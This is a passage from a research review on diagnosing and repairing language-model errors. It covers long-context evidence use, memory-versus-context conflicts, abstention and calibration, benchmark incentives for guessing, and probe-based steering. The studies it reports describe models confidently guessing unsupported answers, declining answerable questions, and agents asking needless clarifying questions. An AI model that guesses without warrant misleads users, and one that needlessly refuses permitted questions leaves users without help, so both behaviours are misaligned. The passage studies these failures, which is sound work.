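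Distraction doesn't explain all of this. In one example, the prompt states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model repeats all three statements, works out that x2 is 100, and then concludes that it doesn't have the value of x2. Accuracy still fell even when the researchers put the evidence right before the question, and when they blocked all attention to the filler. So reordering the prompt or redirecting attention to the evidence would not have fixed these errors.

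Their repair has the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks, this improved GPT-4o by up to 4%. The gain may be small because long prompts reduced GPT-4o's accuracy less to begin with. When the filler was only spaces, its scores on four tasks fell by at most 8.5 points, and one of Gemini's scores rose.

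Having the model recite the evidence should help whether the problem is the evidence's position, distracting text or the prompt's length, so an engineer could try it without knowing which. It can't help if the evidence is missing or the model recites the wrong passage. Shortening the prompt with a search system can make results worse. In Xia's artificial tests, models used evidence better when it was compact. But on realistic questions that combine several documents, the full text gave better results than the passages the search system selected.

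### Conflicts between memory and context

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question about the capital of France. In the later layers, they found memory heads, which promote "Paris", and context heads, which promote "Rome". They identified these heads with path patching, which changes one head's output while holding the other heads fixed.

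Switching off the context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Switching off the memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. On ordinary questions with retrieved passages, where following the text is usually right, recall of the correct answers improved by 6.2% on average. The researchers did not test how switching off these heads affected the models' other abilities.

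A plain instruction sometimes worked about as well as removing attention heads. Telling LLaMA2-7B to follow the prompt raised its use of the false capital stated there from 53.7% to 96.6%, and removing heads raised it to 97.4%. But when the false capital appeared in a longer document, the instruction lowered the model's use of it from 4.0% to 2.2%, while removing heads raised it to 73.4%. Telling the model to rely on memory also lowered the share of answers from memory on the simple prompts, from 46.3% to 36.0%.

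The heads' roles turned out to be less distinct. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined four influential heads in Gemma-2b. Removing any of them made the false answer more likely when the prompt contained one false sentence, but removing two of the four made it less likely when the prompt contained a whole persuasive paragraph. The effects of changing several heads also weren't additive. With such a paragraph, changing the best three heads raised the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

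Their method, JuICE, therefore selects only heads whose effect is consistent across types of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of those outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact, when the prompt contains no false claim, one false sentence or a false paragraph. "Removing heads" is Jin and colleagues' method.

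| Model and repair | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, instruction | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma, removing heads | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2, none | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2, instruction | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2, removing heads | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

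This experiment tests the same repairs on several types of conflict, so we can calculate how much diagnosing the type improves accuracy. Suppose the three types are equally common. Without JuICE, an engineer using Gemma would remove heads only when the prompt contains a false claim, and would get 53.9% right, compared with 48.2% from removing heads every time. With JuICE, choosing the repair by conflict type gains nothing on Gemma and 0.1 points on Llama 2. A better repair made the diagnosis unnecessary, much as self-distillation did for known and unknown facts.

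In all of these prompts, however, the model's memory is right whenever it disagrees with the document. Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the prompt was right, and there they used JuICE to push the model towards the prompt, which raised Gemma's average score from 45.0% to 66.2%. An engineer who chose the wrong direction would turn right answers into wrong ones. It therefore matters most to diagnose which source to trust, and examining the heads won't show this, since a model can store a falsehood as firmly as a fact. Documents can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes as a separate type of conflict, and favouring context over memory doesn't settle which document to believe.

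None of these studies sorts errors by whether the evidence was missing, unused or overridden and then tests better documents, a shorter prompt and changes to attention heads on each group. Li and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it covers only conflicts.

### When adding documents causes the error

A document in the prompt can cause errors even when it doesn't contradict anything. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which, over 60% of the time, models did not use an answer they had learned in training when a passage came before the question, even if the passage was irrelevant.

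*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of adding retrieved passages to the prompt. Pandey first asked small models 1,000 questions without documents, then separated the questions each model got right (known) from those it got wrong (unknown). Qwen2.5-7B got 18.5% right. With passages from an ordinary search, it got 8.0% of the unknown questions right but 51.2% of the known ones wrong. With a passage that contained the words of the right answer, those figures were 14.6% and 41.6%.

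These figures give the overall accuracy of three policies.

| Policy | Ordinary search | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never add passages | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Always add passages | 15.5% | 22.7% |
| Add them only for unknown questions | 25.0% | 30.4% |

Knowing which questions the model can already answer would raise accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with ordinary search and 7.7 with the better passages. These are upper limits, because Pandey identified the known questions by grading the model's answers. Prompting the model to judge for itself when to use the passages didn't replace the diagnosis. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.5% when told to use the passages only if they helped, 12.0% when told to rely on them, and 19.5% without them.

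The evidence is weak for Pandey's conclusion that small models mainly fail to use what they receive. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. Some passage in the sample contained the words of the answer for 75.6% of the questions, but the best search method put such a passage in its top 20 for only 22.9%. Many of the matches were probably accidents, such as the right year in an article about something else, and Joren and colleagues would call those prompts insufficient. Scoring by exact wording also missed some right answers, and counting longer or partial ones would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Poor passages matter less for the finding that documents harm known answers, because a model has no reason to change a right answer even when it is given an unrelated article.

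## Which fix works when the model answers without knowing?

If a model never stored which band first played at the Boardwalk, and the web page in its prompt doesn't mention it, the best available answer is "I don't know", yet many models would name a band. This is a calibration failure, and fixes for it target the model's decision to answer rather than supply the missing fact.

### Confidence and the choice to answer

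A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and gets 35 of them right. It claims 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over such groups, weighted by their size:

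calibration error = 0.5 · |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

If the model learned to claim 70% for the first group, its calibration error would fall to zero, but the user would still get the same 35 wrong answers. Declining the second group of questions would remove 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Misstating confidence and answering when it would be better to abstain are therefore separate faults. A model that claimed 65% for every answer would also be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence wouldn't help in choosing which answers to withhold.

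### A familiar name can switch off refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that show whether a model recognizes a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. One such feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and another to LeBron James.

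Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. All these effects were weaker in two larger models.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar and nothing suppressed the refusal. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku answered with a seemingly random sport.

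This could also explain errors that occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Haiku had apparently learned his name but not which papers he wrote. A model whose training data often mentions the Boardwalk might guess a band for the same reason.

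Anthropic reports results from a handful of prompts, gives no success rates, and used interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma to decline one about a famous player. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training offers some independent support, since it was much less effective on errors that drew on real associations with the subject.

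### Why training leaves models guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain guessing without looking inside the model. Their first argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They treat the model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones, then

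error rate of generated text ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities for texts are, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday follows no pattern, so a classifier can't recognize the right one unless it was in the training data. A well-calibrated model will therefore sometimes generate false birthdays, even if every statement it learned from was true. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is an estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

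Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both errors and refusals earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only a little. They propose to subtract t/(1−t) points for an error and to state this in the prompt. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

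expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The two accounts are compatible, since one describes how a model comes to answer and the other why training left it that way. But they suggest different fixes. If recognizing a name wrongly switches off refusal, engineers could steer the features involved or use them to detect and withhold risky answers. If benchmark scoring rewards guessing, benchmark designers should change it, and developers can reward abstention directly during training.

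### Steering and gating

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested both uses of internal signals on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions came from three datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer or lack the necessary text. Just before the model's first word, they measured

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts a refusal

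A positive margin means the model leans towards answering rather than abstaining. The team found that a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks, typically about 5% of the total, controls this margin. Those that push towards answering tend to act earlier than those that push towards abstaining, which often act too late and too weakly to reverse the decision.

They then strengthened each group up to threefold. They also trained a small classifier on these components' contributions to decide when to abstain.

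| Repair | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Gate | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

The last figure follows from the gate's reported accuracy of 81.4%, assuming that half of the questions were answerable, which fits the other results. Strengthening either group reduced one error but increased the other, and the two rates added up to about 62 points each time. The gate reduced both errors, but it reduced needless refusals more than unsupported answers. This result would be easy to miss in a test that counted only false answers, which is why *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, measures abstaining too much and too little together.

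Choosing the right components mattered. A gate trained on the same number of other components was 69.4% accurate, about the same as no gate. However, an existing detector that uses the model's full activations reached 79.2%, so most of the gain doesn't require finding the circuit. These tests also cover only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as the one about the Boardwalk.

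Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that recognizing the name is not enough in those cases. They found another feature, associated with uncertainty, that separated right from wrong answers in a small Gemma chat model with an AUROC of 0.73. They also found that the unknown-name feature reduces later heads' attention to the name, so strengthening it to steer the model towards refusal may interfere with recalling stored facts.

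### Training models to abstain

Models that abstain at different rates are hard to compare. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do just as well on its most confident 5%. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). They tested three ways of training a model to abstain, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

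Alternatively, they left the original model unchanged and withheld its least confident answers. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. They also tried training the model only to answer correctly, then withholding answers that a probe on its hidden states rated as doubtful. The table shows the average share of wrong answers among those the model gave.

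| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Two of the three methods did worse than leaving the model alone and withholding doubtful answers. TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, did better. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at coverage c into

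error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstaining, and A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D, the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong, averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline, and its whole advantage came from giving more correct answers. TruthRL was meant to fix calibration failures but worked partly by fixing other errors, so its success is weak evidence that guessing was the original problem.

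These figures also show the cost. About 16% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the original models had answered correctly.

How often a trained model abstains is also hard to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward does control the balance between accuracy and false answers. But in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 led one search agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. With a gate, an engineer can change coverage at any time by moving the threshold.

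### Changing the score

A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much a simple repair can reduce accuracy. They tested four models, all since superseded by newer ones, on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". The table gives percentages of all questions, with the percentage of wrong answers calculated from the reported scores.

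| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the formula for the value of diagnosis uses accuracy, a refusal never counts as a repaired error, so identifying a calibration failure seems worthless unless the score gives some credit for abstaining.

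Stating the scoring rule in the prompt works as a fix on its own. When the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, the gap between GPT-5's rates of right and wrong answers grew from 5 to 18 percentage points, and to 30 with the check. But the models remained overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored better by declining every question than by answering without the check. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring, so the experiment shows that such scoring would favour models that abstain well, but not that adopting it would produce them.

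### A refusal does not supply the fact

GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so declining those questions had mostly been sensible, but it left users without the facts they wanted. Better calibration can replace a wrong answer with "I don't know". To give the right one, the model needs a document containing the fact, an edit to the model itself or more training, though thinking before it answers may be enough if it has already stored the fact.

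Supplying a missing fact doesn't stop the model from guessing about other things. An edit about Oasis lets the model answer the Boardwalk question, but it doesn't teach the model to decline a question about a club it knows nothing about. If familiar names do suppress refusal, adding one fact about an obscure club could encourage guesses about its other details, though none of these studies tested this. Retrieval doesn't reliably stop guessing either. One of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets leaves out a document needed to answer a multi-step question, and every model still answered some of those questions. Kalai and colleagues add that search can't find some facts, such as unlisted birthdays.

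Making a model more accurate can make its guesses harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every test. But in Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities, semantic entropy and the model's own judgment of its answers often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe retrained on the new model's hidden states held up better, so developers who improve a model's answers may also need to refit the method they use to decide when to withhold them.

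## Can a model be corrected when it represents the right answer but acts otherwise?

A probe that detects doubtful answers lets developers withhold them, but it doesn't give users the right ones. Researchers who study the knowledge-action gap hope that when the right answer can be read from a model's hidden states, steering might bring it into the output. To show that this gap exists, they need evidence that the states encode the answer itself and not just something correlated with it. Closing the gap requires a change to the states that corrects wrong answers without spoiling right ones.

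### A probe that finds hazards the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether each of 400 patient messages contained a clinical hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 messages hazardous and 256 benign. The model caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it, and they put the gap at 53 percentage points.

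That figure subtracts the share of hazards caught from an AUROC, and the two aren't comparable. A model can catch more hazards just by flagging more messages as hazardous, which would not change an AUROC. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly and the model 70%.

A more serious problem is that the hazardous and benign messages mostly came from different sources. A physician wrote half the messages for the study, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

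| Source | Hazardous | Benign | Hazards the model caught | Benign messages it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | 132 | 68 | 47% | 68% |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 25% | 90% |

A classifier that recognized only the source, and called every written message hazardous, would be right 80% of the time. Two messages from the same source would tie and count half, so its AUROC would be:

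AUROC = (132/144)·(188/256) + ½·[(132/144)·(68/256) + (12/144)·(188/256)] ≈ 0.83

Basu and colleagues don't report testing the probe separately within each source, which would show how much it relies on this shortcut. Their accuracy figures still show that the probe picked up more than the source. It misclassified 15 of the 400 messages, so even if all 15 were written ones, it got 92.5% of the written messages right, compared with 54% for the model. The figures don't show the same for the real messages, because the 15 errors could include all 12 hazards.

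The probe may also have picked up differences in wording. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where a state averaged over the whole message reflects little more than which words the message contains. The same physician wrote the hazardous and the harmless examples, and might have worded them differently. A text-only baseline would help to test this. The probe also learned from the physicians' labels what they count as a hazard, including 21 cases about privacy, while the model was given only a short instruction.

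Some of the model's apparent misses were also scoring errors. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so they overlooked advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the measured share of hazards caught rose from 45% to 73%, which means at least 40 of the 79 apparent misses contained a suitable recommendation. The model still missed 39 hazards, so some gap probably remains, but it is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

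### Four attempts to steer the model

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models act on the hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. The second method changed the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards to their average level in messages the model had handled correctly. The last two subtracted the average state for missed hazards from the average state for caught ones and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. The table gives each method's best result.

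| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added vector, layer 22 ("activation patching") | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Added vector, layer 23 ("separator vector") | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering worked best when it switched the hazard concepts off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering made the model act on those concepts. Switching off random concepts instead corrected more misses (31%) but also lost slightly more correct detections (62%).

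Changing the autoencoder features altered no outcomes, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the method also replaces the layer's state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should have altered at least a few answers, so a bug in the code seems just as likely. The autoencoder was also poor. The team trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, too many for a sparse autoencoder.

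The separator vector did best, though it left three quarters of the misses uncorrected. Its effect was probably more than random disturbance, because at half its best strength it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it corrected. The team ran out of computing time before running the random control at full strength.

Even the 24% may be too high. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They also scored the results with the original list of phrases, so a miss could count as corrected if the steered model only changed "contact the provider" to "call your doctor". And they don't report how often the steered model raised a false alarm on the 256 benign messages. Without that rate, we can't rule out that the vector just made the model more alarmist, which would also correct many misses and lose few detections.

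We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a model that represents a hazard can be made to act on it. The experiments do show that a probe AUROC of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

### Why the best probe is a poor lever

Part of the reason may be that detecting a property and changing it call for different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Let Δμ be the difference between the average states of two classes, such as true and false answers, and let Σ describe how much the states vary within each class. With I as the identity matrix, each value of λ gives a direction

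w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

When λ is very large, this is Δμ. When λ is smaller, the formula gives less weight to dimensions in which the states vary a lot within each class. That helps a probe, which can use a small difference if it is consistent. But steering has to change the state in a way that affects later layers, and a small difference may have little effect on them even if it is consistent.

Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, so better detection doesn't always come with weaker steering.

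A direction that detects an error perfectly can still fail to correct it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a probe distinguished the two perfectly, but adding the average difference between the model's activations for the two made it refuse less often and invent more answers. The team also built a detection direction from the model's output weights, contrasting words that open cautious answers with words that open confident ones. Adding this direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. On a harder test, which used invented facts with plausible names, rotating the direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes words of refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. For a simpler behaviour,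 wrapping output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the formatting and removed it every time.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it doesn't predict steerability. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports a negative result, from small tests. Seven ways of turning a correctness probe into a steering method all changed the outputs, but none in the intended direction.

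Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering on different types of error. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. They called a wrong greedy answer a reachable error if at least one sample was right. If no sample was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the wrong answer and confident when at least four did. They then steered the models towards "unknown". The table's first two columns give the rise in abstentions in percentage points, and the last two give the share of reachable errors that became right.

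| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Reachable errors corrected | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 3% | 9% |

A behavioural diagnosis thus predicted quite well where this repair would work. But as with Cheang and colleagues' refusal training, the experiment includes no second repair for the errors that resist the first. The reachable errors are the closest to a knowledge-action gap, since the model can produce the right answer. Steering corrected about as few of them as random disturbance did, but this was a weak test of steering because the vector pointed towards abstaining, not towards the right answer, and each model had only 33 to 71 such errors.

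### Agents that ask needless questions

A gap between knowledge and action can also affect an AI agent's decisions about using tools. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a model as needing a calculator or search tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten tries without one. By this measure, four models made the wrong choice about using the tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions. Probes of the models' internal states could often detect both the need for a tool and the coming decision, but along nearly unrelated directions. The researchers attribute most of the wrong choices to the step from recognizing the need to acting on it. They did not change any internal states, so they could not test whether the representation of need affects the decision.

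Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, ran such a test on agents that ask unnecessary questions. In their small environment, an agent gets a one-line request, such as to ship the draft for Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act on an item or ask a question. Each request appears twice, once with a list that makes the request clear and once with a list that makes it ambiguous. A fixed rule replaces the human supervisor and marks each needless question. Two human annotators mostly agreed with the rule's labels.

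The method requires models that sometimes ask unnecessary questions and sometimes act without asking, and only five of 13 candidate families qualified. Four of the five models asked a question in response to 84% to 90% of the clear requests, while Phi-4 did so for 36%.

Zavattari and colleagues trained two probes on the model's state just before the reply, one to predict whether the model will ask a question and the other to detect whether the request is ambiguous. In four models, the second probe placed requests that led to needless questions on the clear side, on average 65% to 84% as far from the boundary as requests on which the model acted. In Phi-4 the figure was 29%, so Phi-4 represented these requests as less clear, though still on the clear side on average.

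In two of the four models, the team also changed the representation of ambiguity directly. Making a request look clearer to the model removed at most one of about 75 needless questions, and making it look more ambiguous caused one new question in 25 cases. The second sample is small, but both results suggest that these two models don't use this representation when deciding whether to ask.

The direction that predicts asking did affect the decision. To test it, the team moved the state h along this direction d, a vector of length one, until its component in that direction reached a chosen value c:

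h′ = h + (c − h·d)·d

In the mild version, c is the average for cases where the model acted. The strong version sets c beyond that average by the full distance between the acting and asking cases. The team chose the layer using training examples, then tested it once on new ones.

| Model | Depth of chosen layer | Needless questions removed, strong | Needless questions removed, mild |
|---|---|---|---|
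| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

Random directions removed none at these layers, but the team ran that control only in the mild version, where a random direction hardly moves the state. Only the mild results can therefore be fairly compared with zero. The strong results still show that the change produces sensible actions and not just confusion. On Qwen, 95% of the changed replies acted on the right item.

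### Steering only when the two probes disagree

An agent that never asked questions would avoid needless ones, but it would also act on ambiguous requests. Zavattari and colleagues therefore steered Qwen only when one probe classified the request as clear and the other predicted that Qwen would ask a question. They tested this gate on 200 new requests in each of three runs. The supervisor monitors only some of the requests, so the table reports both its interventions and all failures.

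| Run | Interventions, no repair | With prompt instruction | With gated steering | All failures, no repair | All failures, gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 80 | 9 | 91 | 24 |
| 2 | 65 | 66 | 0 | 86 | 17 |
| 3 | 72 | 82 | 2 | 95 | 16 |

Gated steering removed 74% to 83% of the failures. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every run, though by only one in one of the runs. This is good evidence that steering can do something a simple instruction can't, at least for one small model. But the team tried only one instruction, and a different wording or a more capable model might have done better. Gated steering also made the model act on ambiguous requests without asking more often, and sending the wrong draft can be much worse than asking an unnecessary question. Over the three runs, the model did this on 28 of about 300 ambiguous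 requests, up from 19.

The probes were more useful for deciding when to steer than for deciding how. On Gemma, steering along the probe's direction worked less well than steering along a second direction, built from the difference between instructions to always ask and to never ask. In the mild version, the second direction removed all 76 needless questions, while the probe's direction removed nine. With the same gate, the second direction reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the probe's. On Qwen, the probe's direction did better, removing 15 of 74 needless questions compared with 5.

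### Putting the correction into the weights

Steering requires access to the model's states on every request. To avoid this, Zavattari and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the supervisor's corrections. They applied LoRA either to all layers or only to those around the layer they had located. A run passed if it at least halved both the interventions and the supervisor's workload, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lowered the score on a general ability test by at most five points.

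| Model | Located layers only, runs passed | All layers, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training only the located layers reliably gave better results on one of the five models. On Qwen, it reduced the workload by about 85% in every run, while training all layers stopped the model from asking 11 to 14 legitimate questions each time. On gemma, training the located layers taught the model never to ask. When the team varied the number of layers trained, gemma failed to learn the corrections with three and learned to stop asking altogether with 8 to 12. It learned to ask about ambiguous requests and act on clear ones only when 18 of its 26 layers were trained.

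Training all layers passed in 9 of the 13 runs, and training the located layers passed in 4. Choosing the better method for each model would have passed in 12. Because choosing correctly would help a lot, the team looked for a way to predict which method would work better and wrote down each prediction before seeing the result.

Their first rule was based on the angle between the two steering directions, which were almost unrelated in Qwen and strongly related in gemma. It predicted that training the located layers would work when the directions were unrelated. In OLMo-3 they were even less related than in Qwen, yet that method failed and training all layers succeeded. The team then wrote down a second rule, which predicted that if the located layer was near the middle of the network, training only the layers around it would make the model lose too many legitimate questions. Both rules correctly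 predicted a failure on Mistral-Nemo. On Phi-4 their predictions differed, and both were wrong. The first rule predicted a pass, but the workload fell by only 28%, which was too little. Contrary to the second rule, the model kept enough of its legitimate questions. The team had decided beforehand when to stop proposing rules, and did not try a third.

Zavattari and colleagues also say that the two patterns in the ambiguity probe call for different fixes. If a model perceives a request as clear but asks for clarification anyway, the fix should target its decision, and if it misreads the request, the fix should target its perception. They did not test this claim by trying to improve any model's perception of ambiguity, and they leave the comparison to future work. Their existing results offer the claim little support. Changing the decision directly worked best on Phi-4, the one model whose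 perception was supposedly at fault. Among the four models that perceived the requests as clear, training all layers failed on Qwen and mostly worked on the others. The diagnosis may be correct, but so far it hasn't predicted which fix works.

### A changed decision is not yet a repair

In that environment, an agent that stops asking usually does the right thing, because its only alternative is to act. With more options, it can replace one error with another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies models that choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. Its method, SAKIKO, sorts errors by the action the model should have chosen and the one it chose. When a probe on the hidden states detects a likely error of one kind, SAKIKO adds a vector computed for that kind.

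On 548 test questions, the probe triggered steering for 293 of Phi-3.5-mini's decisions, 200 of them wrong and 93 right.

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Same error | 47 |
| Wrong | Different error | 46 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 decisions and broke 52, a net gain of 55 that raised accuracy from 48% to 58%. This is an improvement if all errors are equally bad. However, steering broke 56% of the correct decisions it was applied to, and nearly a third of the errors it changed became other errors. The net gain doesn't show either problem, because it subtracts broken decisions from corrections and leaves out changes from one error to another.

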